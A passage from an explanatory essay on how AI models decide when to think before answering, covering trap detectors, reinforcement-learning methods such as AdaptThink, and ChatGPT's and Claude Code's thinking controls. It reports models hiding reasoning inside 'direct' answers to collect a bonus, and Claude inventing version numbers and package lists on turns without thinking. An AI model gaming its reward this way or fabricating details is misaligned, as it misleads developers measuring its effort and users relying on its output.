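Such cues have the advantage of working even when a question looks easy. "How many paracetamol tablets can I take?" is plainly about medicine, however routine it seems. But higher stakes increase the harm when thinking makes an answer worse, as well as the benefit when it makes one better. If b were 0.02, thinking about the same medical question would lose about $17 on average, so a developer should first check that thinking improves answers on that topic. Topic cues also wouldn't help with the car-wash question, which doesn't sound important.

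### What an imperfect detector is worth

A system could combine several of these signals into one detector. Suppose it catches 80% of traps and wrongly flags 10% of plain questions, and that 2% of questions are traps. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Plain questions | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 11.4% of questions. Only 14% of those are traps, so six out of seven warnings are false, but a flagged question is still seven times as likely to be a trap as the average question.

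Suppose that direct answers are wrong on every trap and right on every plain question. Then q is 14% for flagged questions and about 0.45% for the rest. With f = 0.6, b = 0.002 and C = $0.005 as before, thinking about a flagged question is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than six cents, while thinking about an unflagged one is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $7. Between those two amounts, the system should think only about the questions the detector flags. Above $7, it should think about every question, because mistakes on the four traps the detector missed would cost too much.

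The detector matters even more if thinking often does harm. With b = 0.02, thinking about every question was never worth the cost, but thinking about only the questions the detector flags is worth it once a mistake costs more than about seven cents. This is because the system then skips most of the questions where thinking could spoil a right answer.

These results depend on how common traps are, which nobody has measured well. If only 0.2% of questions were traps, the same detector would flag about 10% of questions, and fewer than 2% of those would be traps. The 80% figure is also an average across all traps. A detector is likely to catch obvious traps more often, so the ones it misses may also be the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

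### Deciding before or after the first answer

A system can triage a question before answering, or it can write a direct answer first and then decide whether to check it. Triage before answering is faster, but the system can use only the question. Once it has an answer, it can also use token probabilities, P(True) and disagreement, and it can compare the answer with the question. For example, a model that has written "eight" can check whether eight fits "all but nine died".

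Writing the answer first adds little cost when answers are short. The system uses that answer for every question it decides not to think about, so it wastes only the drafts it replaces. With the detector above, it would replace 114 drafts of 36 tokens each per 1,000 questions, at a total cost of about 8 cents. The waste would be much greater for long reports.

A more serious problem is that a model may defend its first answer instead of testing it. Cox and colleagues pushed small models towards the opposite answer by changing their internal activity as they reasoned. Some models invented facts to support the new answer, including one that wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. The researchers had planted these answers, but a model's own wrong answer might have a similar effect. To avoid this, the system could have the model solve the problem again without seeing the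 draft, or have another model check the draft. A specific question can also work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected itself after Jo asked how the car would get washed.

*You Only Think Once* (2026) describes another safeguard, used in a system that answers questions about images. The model writes several direct answers, and a probe estimates how likely each is to be right. The model thinks only if no answer gets enough support. Its conclusion then counts as one weighted vote alongside the direct answers, so one bad line of reasoning can't automatically overrule them. This should lower b but could also lower f, because several wrong direct answers can outvote a correct conclusion.

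Checking an answer after drafting it also works only if nobody has acted on it yet. Many assistants display text as they write it, so they would have to hold the answer back or correct it after the user has seen it. An assistant that has texted the wrong person can't take the message back. Systems could therefore look for cues about the stakes in the conversation before answering, and use checks that need a draft only when the answer can wait.

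## How are models trained to choose when to think?

A developer can train the model itself to decide when to think, instead of adding a detector. Most published methods start with a model that can either think before answering or answer directly. It answers directly when the marker that ends thinking comes first. These methods then train the model on questions whose answers a program can check, and reward a correct direct answer slightly more than a correct answer after thinking. The model therefore learns to answer directly wherever that is nearly as accurate.

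### AdaptThink step by step

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, first tested whether skipping the thinking would make answers much less accurate. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate R1's thinking, and 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500) at five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, direct answers were about as accurate as answers after thinking, and they were slightly more accurate on the easiest level.

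Their aim was to have the model answer directly as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original. They turned this into a score for each attempt:

score = bonus (if the answer is direct) + 1 (if it is right) − original model's accuracy on that question

Suppose the original model solves a problem 90% of the time and the bonus for answering directly is 0.05. Suppose also that the model is now right 92% of the time after thinking and 89% of the time without. On average, thinking then scores 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 and answering directly scores 0.05 + 0.89 − 0.90 = 0.04, so training makes direct answers to that problem more likely. If direct answers were right only 80% of the time, they would score −0.05, and training would make thinking more likely.

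The original model almost never skips its thinking, so at first there would be no direct answers to score. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the first token of each attempt during training. Half the attempts began with the marker that ends the thinking, and half with a word that usually opens it, such as "Alright". This also kept the model from permanently abandoning either mode. With ordinary reinforcement learning, responses to the MATH500 problems never got much shorter than 3,500 tokens. With the forced first token, they fell below 2,000.

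After training on about 40,000 mathematics problems, the 7B model directly answered 99.6% of school problems, 76.6% of MATH500 problems and 6.3% of the much harder AIME problems. Its responses became 40% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

### What the bonus costs in accuracy

The bonus sets how much thinking must improve accuracy to be worthwhile. Under the earlier rule, thinking is worthwhile when the errors it prevents would cost more than the thinking does. AdaptThink counts every error as 1, so its bonus corresponds to the cost of thinking divided by the cost of an error. If thinking costs 0.62 cents, as in the earlier example, a bonus of 0.05 implies that every error costs about 12 cents. If an error would cost $1,000, the matching bonus is about 0.000006.

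Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using six sizes of bonus. Four of them show the pattern:

| Bonus | Change in accuracy from the original | Change in length | Direct answers, school problems | Direct answers, MATH500 | Direct answers, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 points | −33% | 70% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 points | −36% | 56% | 67% | 20% |
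| 0.05 | +2.4 points | −53% | 87% | 77% | 40% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 points | −65% | 92% | 90% | 84% |

The extra practice improved the model even without a bonus, so the fairer baseline is the first row, where the model was trained without one. A bonus of 0.05 seems to halve token use and improve accuracy compared with the original model, but accuracy is 3.1 points lower than in the first row. A bonus of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 6.0 points from that baseline, including about 2 points on school problems and 8 on each of the harder sets. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since even a bonus of 0.01 came with a loss of 2.7 points.

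Other methods reward direct answers far more generously. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct answer 2 points if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while an answer after thinking earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A direct answer with probability p of being right therefore earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Even if thinking always gave the right answer, the reward would favour skipping it once p exceeded two thirds, which allows up to one error in three. The trained models still became more accurate on competition mathematics while using about half the tokens, but using the same reward for questions about medicines would be reckless.

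### Why training can collapse into one mode

In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, but their model soon answered every question directly, however hard it was. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) explain in *Learning When to Think* that the choice between thinking and answering directly reinforces itself. If one mode has a slight advantage, the model tries it more often, so that mode collects more reward and crowds out the other.

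Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* that the scoring formula used for DeepSeek-R1 makes this worse. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in all eight attempts. The six direct answers get a reward of 1.05, and the two that involve thinking get 1. The formula subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the direct answers scores of about +0.6 and the others about −1.7. Training then discourages thinking as if it had produced wrong answers. Even a bonus of 0.001 for direct answers would give the same scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. AdaptThink avoids this by leaving out the division.

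The length of attempts causes a second problem. The standard method averages over the tokens in each attempt, so the token that selects the mode gets 1/300 of the weight in a 300-token attempt but only 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token attempt. Because attempts with thinking are longer, the model learns much less from choosing to think than from choosing not to.

Xu and colleagues first score each attempt on correctness alone, then add a bonus to correct direct answers, so a correct answer after thinking never gets a negative score. They also reduce the effect of response length and give ten times the usual weight to the token that selects whether to think or answer directly. Without that extra weight, the balance between the two modes hardly changed during training. Their 7B model answered 77.6% of MATH-500 questions directly and got 92.4% right overall, compared with 90.6% for a version that always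 thought. AdaptThink, trained from the same starting point, answered 77.8% directly and got 91.1% right overall. The two methods skipped thinking about equally often, but Xu and colleagues' method got six or seven more of the 500 questions right. That difference could be chance, although the lead was larger on the harder AIME problems.

Wang and colleagues reward the mode token, which selects between thinking and answering directly, separately from the rest of the response. Early in training, the reward favors uncertainty between the modes, and later it favors committing to one. The method also compares the modes' accuracy on the same question, with a safeguard against small samples. For example, if thinking was right 13 times out of 15 and the only direct answer was right, that one success is poor evidence that answering directly is more accurate.

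Kassenaar and colleagues used three modes: almost no thinking, short thinking and long thinking. An answer counts as wrong if it runs past 1,024 tokens in the first mode or 3,000 in the second, and an adjustment also favours whichever mode the model underuses. On MATH500, their small model used 41% fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

An earlier version with two modes collapsed when trained on Countdown, a number puzzle. The puzzles were all about equally difficult, so training gave the model no incentive to treat some differently. A model can learn when to think only if the better mode varies across its training questions.

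### Thinking that moves into the answer

A bonus for direct answers can also encourage a model to move its reasoning into the answer, where training doesn't count it as thinking. The model can produce the marker that ends the thinking, reason at length in the answer and still receive the bonus. Gan and colleagues found an extreme case in an early stage of another method, AutoThink. On AIME problems, its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for those with explicit thinking.

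Their remedy is a separate length limit for each question. When the model thinks, it normally finishes with a short write-up of the solution. A direct answer may be at most twice as long as the average write-up, and longer answers score −2 even if they are right. This limit kept disguised thinking below 10% of direct answers on every test set. Disguised thinking was less of a problem for AdaptThink to begin with. Words such as "wait" appeared in 4.2% of the 7B model's direct answers, up from 0.9% before training.

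Disguised thinking can appear even without a bonus. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models only in their direct mode and rewarded right answers. The 8B model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many words like "wait". When the researchers reset the small part of its internal activity that distinguishes the two modes, three quarters of the improvement disappeared. The model had mostly learned to use its thinking mode's habits in its answers. A developer who counts only the tokens before the marker would miss this thinking.

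### Paying less for long thinking on easy questions

AdaptThink decides only whether to think. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, also train the model how long to think, based on how often the original model solved each question and how many tokens it usually needed. A right direct answer earns a bonus of 0.05. A right answer after thinking earns

bonus = 0.05 × e^(−success rate × tokens used ÷ usual tokens)

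The success rate here is 0.9 times the share of attempts that the original model got right. If the original model always solved the question, thinking for the usual length earns a bonus of 0.020, and skipping the thinking adds another 0.030. If it succeeded in only one of 16 attempts, thinking earns 0.047, and skipping it adds only 0.003. The reward therefore does little to discourage thinking on hard questions.

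After training, the model thought before answering roughly 20% of the easiest MATH-500 questions and over 70% of the hardest. On the hardest level, its accuracy was 70.7%, almost the same as the original model's 71.0%, and it used a third fewer tokens. AdaptThink used even fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell to 65.2%.

Choosing when to think wasn't the main source of the improvement, though. A version that always thought, but learned to control how long, did slightly better than the full method on several test sets. The closest these tests come to trap questions is a set of altered school problems, some with irrelevant statements added. The always-thinking version solved 86.8% of them at least once in three tries, compared with 85.7% for the full method and 79.4% for the original model. Adding the direct mode shortened the average response on these problems from 1,652 tokens to 1,052. The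 original model had used only 590, so both versions had learned to think more about them.

### How developers train effort levels

Effort levels let the user or developer make part of the decision. OpenAI hasn't published how it trains its levels, but Raschka describes two likely methods. In the first, the model learns to imitate examples that pair a label such as "low" with short thinking and "high" with long thinking. In the second, reinforcement learning penalizes each token more heavily when the prompt specifies low effort. Developers can also combine the two methods.

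The makers of several open models have disclosed more, according to Raschka:

- Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, sees a number between 0 and 1 in its instructions during training, and the cost of each token depends on that number.
- For DeepSeek V4, the developers trained separate specialists with different length penalties and then taught one model to imitate them all.
- Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, one for each of three effort levels in general tasks, general agent work and coding.
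- Nemotron 3 Ultra learned its medium level partly from examples written by GPT-OSS-120B, and also practised answering after its thinking had been cut off at random points.

On simple tasks with checkable answers, Kimi K3 normally earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but any response that exceeds its token budget earns −1. A wrong answer within the budget therefore scores higher than a right answer that exceeds it. If the low-effort budget is too small for the model to check a question with a hidden trap, guessing earns a higher reward than finishing the check.

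An earlier model, Kimi K2.5, was held to its budget less strictly. Its developers applied the budget only to problems the model already solved reliably, and alternated between training with and without it. This cut token use by 25–30% with little change in test scores.

Fixed budgets also require someone to know in advance how hard a question is. *E1* instead describes training a model on a relative effort setting, so that the length of its thinking at full effort still depends on the question. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers an open recipe for effort levels like those of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Effort levels can reduce or increase thinking on all questions, but the model still has to identify which ones need it.

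### What the training questions leave out

Zhang, Gan, Xu, Shim and their colleagues all relied mainly on the same collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues first trained their models to imitate about 1.2 million example answers, also in mathematics. Mathematics is convenient because a program can check the answers, but most of these problems look as though they need working out. A model that learns to tell easy algebra from hard algebra has had little practice with questions that only look easy.

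The recipe could in principle handle traps. If the sheep question were in the training set with the right answer, direct answers would often fail and the model would learn to think about it. But the model chooses whether to think in its first token, before it has examined the question. If it can't yet distinguish traps from the plain questions they resemble, it has to treat them all alike. With a bonus of 0.05, training favors thinking only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 points across the whole group. Suppose direct answers fail on every trap and thinking fixes 60% of those failures. Traps would have to make up more than 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 8%, of the group. If they made up 2%, the model would learn to answer every question in the group directly, including the traps.

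These methods also treat every error as equally bad, so they penalize a wrong answer about a triangle as much as they would a wrong drug dose. They leave out ambiguous questions too. Shim and colleagues tested on altered school problems, but removed those that couldn't be answered because information was missing, to keep the grading consistent.

Aggarwal and colleagues' test of AdaptThink suggested that what a model learns from mathematics carries over only partly to other subjects. AdaptThink's 7B model answered nearly all school mathematics problems directly but only 16% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Thinking more often on MMLU may have been sensible, since always answering directly would have lowered the original model's score by 12 points.

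Some training comes closer to everyday requests. Wang and colleagues used questions about documents, such as which department issued a memo. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models to stop thinking once they had identified missing information, which made them abstain more often. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason about risky requests. These last two methods teach a model what to do with its thinking rather than when to start. Training doesn't require checkable answers, since Kimi K3's developers used learned reward models and comparisons between responses for tasks without them.

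### A proposal for training on easy-looking questions

A developer could combine these methods to train a model to check a question for traps, ambiguity and risk when deciding whether to think before answering. None of the studies above tested the proposal that follows.

The practice questions would come in matched plain and trap versions. For example, a person going to a car wash might need the car washed in one version and want a gift card in the other. Someone asking about paracetamol might have already taken a cold remedy, or just honey and lemon. A dog owner might give the dog's weight or leave it out. The grading would have to count invented problems and pointless clarifying questions as mistakes, so that a model that raised a problem every time would fail half of the questions, as in the selectivity tests.

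The reward would depend on the stakes:

reward = −cost of a mistake (if the answer is wrong) − price per token × thinking tokens

If a stretch of thinking costs 0.62 cents and a mistake on a trivia question costs ten cents, thinking would pay only if it prevented at least one error in every 16 questions. For medical questions, where a mistake costs $1,000, preventing one error in 160,000 would be enough. But a single medical error would then count as much as 10,000 trivia errors, which could make training erratic. Capping the cost of a mistake at $10 would make training steadier, and thinking about medical questions would still pay if it prevented one error in 1,600.

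The developer would also have to avoid dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so would remove most of the effect of the stakes. If half the attempts at a question are right, the standard formula gives the right ones about +1 and the wrong ones about −1, whether a mistake costs ten cents or $1,000.

The penalty per token discourages needless thought, but it isn't obvious which thought is needless. A brief check of the gift-card question is useful if the model needs it to find out which version it has been given. The model would have to learn restraint mostly from large numbers of ordinary questions, like the one about centimetres in a metre. If half of the everyday questions in training contained a trap, the model would learn to check all of them for traps, so the mix should be close to real use or the rewards should correct for the difference. The penalty should also cover reasoning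 that the model moves into its answer, perhaps with a limit like the one used by Gan and colleagues.

The main risk is that the model learns what trap questions look like instead of what makes them traps. It might learn to think whenever a question mentions walking and driving, but still answer the paracetamol question immediately. Matched versions prevent the simplest shortcuts because they differ by only a few words. But the pairs could share other features that real requests usually lack, such as a short story that ends in a choice between two options. Different writers, longer conversations and varied formats would make such shortcuts less useful. The developer should also leave entire kinds of trap out of training, such as every question about combining medicines, and test whether the model still thinks before answering them.

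## Who makes the choice in deployed assistants, and what has gone wrong?

A company can train a model to choose well when to think, then put it in a product where a router makes that choice before the model sees the question, or where the user makes it with a slider. In late 2026, ChatGPT leaves the choice mostly to individual users, while Claude and Gemini usually make it themselves, within a level that users or developers can change. OpenAI tried a router first and withdrew it in stages. Most people seem to keep the default, so the company that sets it makes much of the decision for them.

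### The arrangements in late 2026

| Product | What happens by default | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go (a cheap subscription) | Quick answers | Press "Think" for a harder question |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | The user's chosen level applies | Move a slider from "Instant" upwards |
| ChatGPT Business | "Instant" can add thinking by itself | Adjust this under "Higher intelligence" |
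| Claude, for developers | Claude decides, at high or medium effort | Effort level and written instructions |
| Gemini, for developers | Gemini decides, at a level that varies by model | Thinking level |
| Gemini app | Standard thinking | Select "Extended thinking" |

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that on the Plus and Pro plans, Instant doesn't move to a higher level for a complex request, even if the user writes "think harder". In late November, OpenAI still directed these subscribers to the model picker. The Business plan works most like the old router. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that automatic reasoning may use up a person's reasoning allowance even while Instant is still selected.

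Users also have less control over thinking time than they appear to. In early 2026 OpenAI explained that it tunes thinking time separately for each model and would keep adjusting it, so even when a user always selects Medium, OpenAI decides how much thinking that setting involves.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google lowered the default thinking level from high to medium, because medium gave very good results on many tasks and was faster and cheaper. The lowest level, "minimal", doesn't guarantee that thinking is off, according to *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese edition of Google's developer guide. According to 9to5Google, the Gemini app's menu used to describe standard thinking as "Best for most questions" and extended thinking as "Complex problem solving". In July 2026 Google removed the standard option and left only "Extended Thinking", according to Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change*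 (2026).

With such labels, people have to judge a question by how hard it looks. Someone asking about paracetamol tablets would have no reason to choose "Complex problem solving".

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent each request either to a fast model or to a reasoning model. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models in this way dates from around 2018.

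According to OpenAI, the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had explicitly asked the model to think. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

Signals from users can miss traps, just as complaints can, because people who don't spot a trap have no reason to object to the answer. They might even prefer it to a slower reply with a warning. Measured correctness could reveal such mistakes, but only if OpenAI's tests included trap questions and counted any necessary warning as part of a correct answer.

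The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that use had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Before the router, then, hardly any free users chose a reasoning model themselves. The figures count users rather than questions and don't show whether the extra thinking improved the answers. The launch also replaced the models, so the router may not account for the whole rise.

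Some people disliked losing the choice. OpenAI soon added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes this as a shift away from automatic routing, though Altman still expected most people to want Auto. That November, OpenAI moved part of the routing into the fast model itself. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide to think for longer on hard prompts.

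### Routing people in distress

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use of routing. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The system decided whether to switch for each message (Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Turley was responding to "strong reactions" to replies in chats with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had mentioned its plan before, but ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked, so people who had chosen GPT-4o could get a reply from another model without knowing it.

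This kind of routing responds to the stakes of a message rather than its difficulty. "I can't sleep again" is easy to answer, but the reply may matter a great deal if the person is in crisis. The complaint about secrecy is a good one, but it isn't an argument against the routing itself, because ChatGPT could have named the model under each reply. A visible switch might make some people feel watched and discourage them from mentioning their distress, but they might feel worse if they discovered a hidden one.

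Routing by emotional tone also covers only some of the questions that need care. A calm question about paracetamol might not trigger it, even if a wrong answer could injure the person who asked.

### Why OpenAI withdrew the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for free and Go users, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model.

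OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source told WIRED that reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question, and that the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting adds that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money. These explanations are compatible, since faster replies would both please users and save money.

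OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short, which also suggests that many people dislike waiting. But a preference for speed doesn't show that the quick answers were good enough, because people notice a delay more easily than a trap the model missed.

The router also offered a very coarse choice. Several minutes is a long time to wait for a model to check whether a car has to be at the car wash, when a sentence or two of thinking might be enough. The router's unpopularity is therefore evidence against sending everyday questions to slow models, but only weak evidence against a brief check.

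After the withdrawal, OpenAI also stopped sending free users' messages to a slower model when they showed signs of distress. It justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. A slower model doesn't need to take over if the faster model's direct answers are safe enough, though thinking has improved safety in some models and not in others.

### What replaced it

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how it gave way to manual controls during 2026:

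- On June 10, subscribers got a setting that controlled whether Instant could switch to Medium for requests that needed more reasoning.
- On August 6, they got a slider for the amount of thought.
- On August 14, free and Go users got a "Think" button on the web.
- On September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro, but kept automatic switching "for safety purposes".

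The September note gives no reason for the change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one. By August 2026 it had done so for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI no longer needed a router to choose between models, but someone still had to decide how long the single model thought, and OpenAI left that decision to the user.

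OpenAI advises people to keep the slider low for everyday questions and raise it for planning, research or coding. This advice is sensible for most questions but works badly for trap questions, because a person who could spot the trap would probably not need to ask the question.

A company can compensate by improving the quick answers. In OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant. If the older model had made errors in 10% of its responses, the newer one would have made them in about 3%. OpenAI doesn't specify how much thinking the newer model did in this test, so some of the improvement may have come from more thinking instead of better quick answers.

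GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, handles the delay differently. It can start answering while it is still thinking, then add to the answer. This suits a long explanation, but someone who reads "eight tablets" and closes the app won't see a warning that arrives ten seconds later.

### Adaptive thinking in Claude

Anthropic offers developers five effort levels, from low to max. At low effort, Claude skips thinking for simple tasks. At medium, the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it might skip thinking for simple queries. At high, the default for most other models, it thinks about most requests that would benefit from it.

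No level guarantees that Claude will think before a particular answer. Even at the two highest levels, it can skip thinking on requests that only process a tool's results. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. This could matter for the person who mentioned a cold remedy in the morning and asks about paracetamol in the evening, because Claude tends to think less by the time the remedy is far back in the conversation.

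Developers can also steer Claude with written instructions. The one quoted earlier, for cases where Claude thinks too often, ends "When in doubt, respond directly." But Claude's doubt about whether a question has a simple answer may be its only sign that the question is harder than it looks, and Claude would have to ignore that sign to follow the instruction. A developer whose product deals with medicines might instead want Claude to think first when in doubt.

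Asking Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer "without deliberating" doesn't reliably reduce its thinking. Anthropic tells developers to try a lower effort level first, and to measure the effect of any such instruction on a sample of their own traffic.

### Lower effort in Claude Code

Two separate problems with thinking came to light in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default thinking setting, and thinking was also missing at a high setting.

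Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with the default effort set to high. For some users, it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had given "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" for most tasks, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

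Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector to help people raise the level, but most kept the medium default. On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort as the default. It called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff" and said users preferred to start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

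The complaints were partly about disclosure. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users thought Anthropic had made the change quietly, and that some suspected it of saving scarce computing power. Anthropic replied that it had listed the change in its changelog and shown a pop-up, and denied degrading its models to cope with demand. At the time, some paying users of Anthropic's desktop apps couldn't change the effort level.

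The lowered default can't explain everything that went wrong. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, apparently wrote a widely shared analysis of the decline. It found that in late February, before the default changed, Claude began to read fewer files before editing code, and it linked the decline to shallower thinking. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning.

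Anthropic later identified two other faults. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier thinking in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful. From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to keep replies short made its coding worse and lowered its score on one test by 3%. Neither fault involved the choice of when to think, so we can't tell from user complaints in these weeks how much harm the lower effort did.

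### What five transcripts can show

Cherny also investigated complaints from a user whose sessions had run at high effort throughout. He read five transcripts and posted his findings on Hacker News under the name bcherny. Claude had invented a version number for a payment service, part of the identifier for a saved version of a program, and a list of software packages. It had written no thinking on the turns where it invented these details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

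Cherny suggested that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and offered a setting that replaced it with a fixed reasoning budget. One user reported that the setting made a huge difference. Another user tried it but soon had similar failures, including a long series of self-corrections, and concluded that turning adaptive thinking off wasn't the solution.

The transcripts show that even at high effort, Claude skipped thinking on some turns and then made things up. This fits Anthropic's warning that no effort level guarantees thinking. It also fits the risk that a model judging difficulty for itself will skip thinking on steps that look trivial, such as filling in a version number.

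They can't show how often this happens, because the user had submitted the sessions to report a problem. Nor do they show that skipping the thinking caused the mistakes. Suppose thinking made no difference, and a share s of all turns had none. The chance that three independent mistakes would all fall on turns without thinking is then

chance = s × s × s

If Claude skipped thinking on 20% of turns, the chance of seeing this pattern by coincidence would be 0.8%, and the pattern would be striking. If it skipped thinking on 90% of turns, which is possible in a session full of routine tool use, the chance would be 73%. Cherny didn't report how often Claude skipped thinking. A useful count would include the turns where Claude skipped thinking and was right.

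As with the dog's weight, more thinking couldn't have produced the missing facts. It could have helped only by leading Claude to look them up or admit that it didn't know.

Anthropic's later account attributes the reports of quality problems to the lowered default, the bug and the instruction about short replies, and doesn't mention Cherny's explanation. He had described it as still under investigation, so Anthropic may have rejected it or treated it as a separate matter.

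### Who should decide?

Users know things that the company doesn't, such as how long they are willing to wait and whether they are asking about a medication out of curiosity or are about to take it. This is a good reason to let them ask for more thinking or cut it short. But they can't be the only ones to decide, because they often can't tell an easy question from one that only looks easy.

Users also tend to keep the default setting, so when a company moves the choice to a menu, most people will still get whatever the company selected. Claude Code users kept the default even after Anthropic showed them the selector. Free ChatGPT users did the same before the router was introduced.

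Companies have a financial reason to choose less thinking. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day, and the assistant thinks for 312 tokens each time, as in the earlier example. At a list price of $20 per million tokens, the thinking costs about $1.87 a month. That would be more than a third of the $5 price The Decoder gives for the Go subscription, and free users pay nothing. The real cost to OpenAI is probably much lower, because list prices include a profit and its everyday models are smaller.

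Developers pay Anthropic for every thinking token. A company that charges this way can earn more when its model thinks needlessly, although it may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Lowering the default amount of thinking therefore sometimes saves money for the customer rather than the provider.

User satisfaction doesn't settle whether an assistant should deliberate. ChatGPT's free users reportedly preferred speed, while Claude Code's users wanted more intelligence. This may be partly because programmers can run the code and see it fail. People who ask a chatbot about tablets or travel rules can't test the answer that way, so their complaints will tend to be about the delay.

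The user's setting should probably be a starting point that the system can exceed. A person could choose Instant for everyday use, and the assistant would still make a brief check when a question concerned medicine, money or an action it couldn't undo. It should tell the user when it is checking, let them skip the check, and warn them before counting it against their usage allowance. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it kept automatic switching for safety after dropping it for difficulty.

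Someone who chose Instant might reasonably object if the company overrode that choice. But a 50-token check would usually add only a short delay, and the company could limit such checks to topics where it has found in testing that thinking prevents serious mistakes. Where thinking doesn't help, the company should leave the user's choice alone.

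## How can the choice be checked?

An assistant's records show only the answer it gave, whether directly or after thinking. To check whether it chose well between the two, a developer has to generate the answer it would have given the other way and compare them.

### Why averages aren't enough

Take the earlier detector, which flags 114 of 1,000 questions, including 16 of the 20 traps. With the same assumptions about what thinking costs and how often it corrects or spoils an answer, four systems would compare as follows:

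| The system thinks about | Mistakes | Accuracy | Total cost, $1 per mistake | Total cost, $10 per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 20.0 | 98.0% | $20.00 | $200.00 |
| 114 random questions | 18.9 | 98.1% | $19.43 | $189.12 |
| The 114 flagged questions | 10.6 | 98.9% | $11.17 | $106.53 |
| Every question | 10.0 | 99.0% | $14.96 | $104.60 |

The two systems in the middle use the same number of thinking tokens, but one of them chooses at random which questions to think about. Their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point, and a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss a difference that small.

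Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If a system gives one dangerous drug dose in every 10,000 answers, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, and a slight improvement at film trivia would hide that.

Something similar happened on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports an overall score of 62.6% for GPT-5.4, close to GPT-5.2's 63.3%. But GPT-5.4 asked for much less context, and OpenAI lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing among the model's main weaknesses. That could matter a great deal to someone who asks about paracetamol and doesn't mention a cold remedy.

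A better measure expresses mistakes and thinking in the same unit and compares the system's triage with the two simplest rules:

loss = cost with triage − cost of always thinking or never thinking, whichever is cheaper

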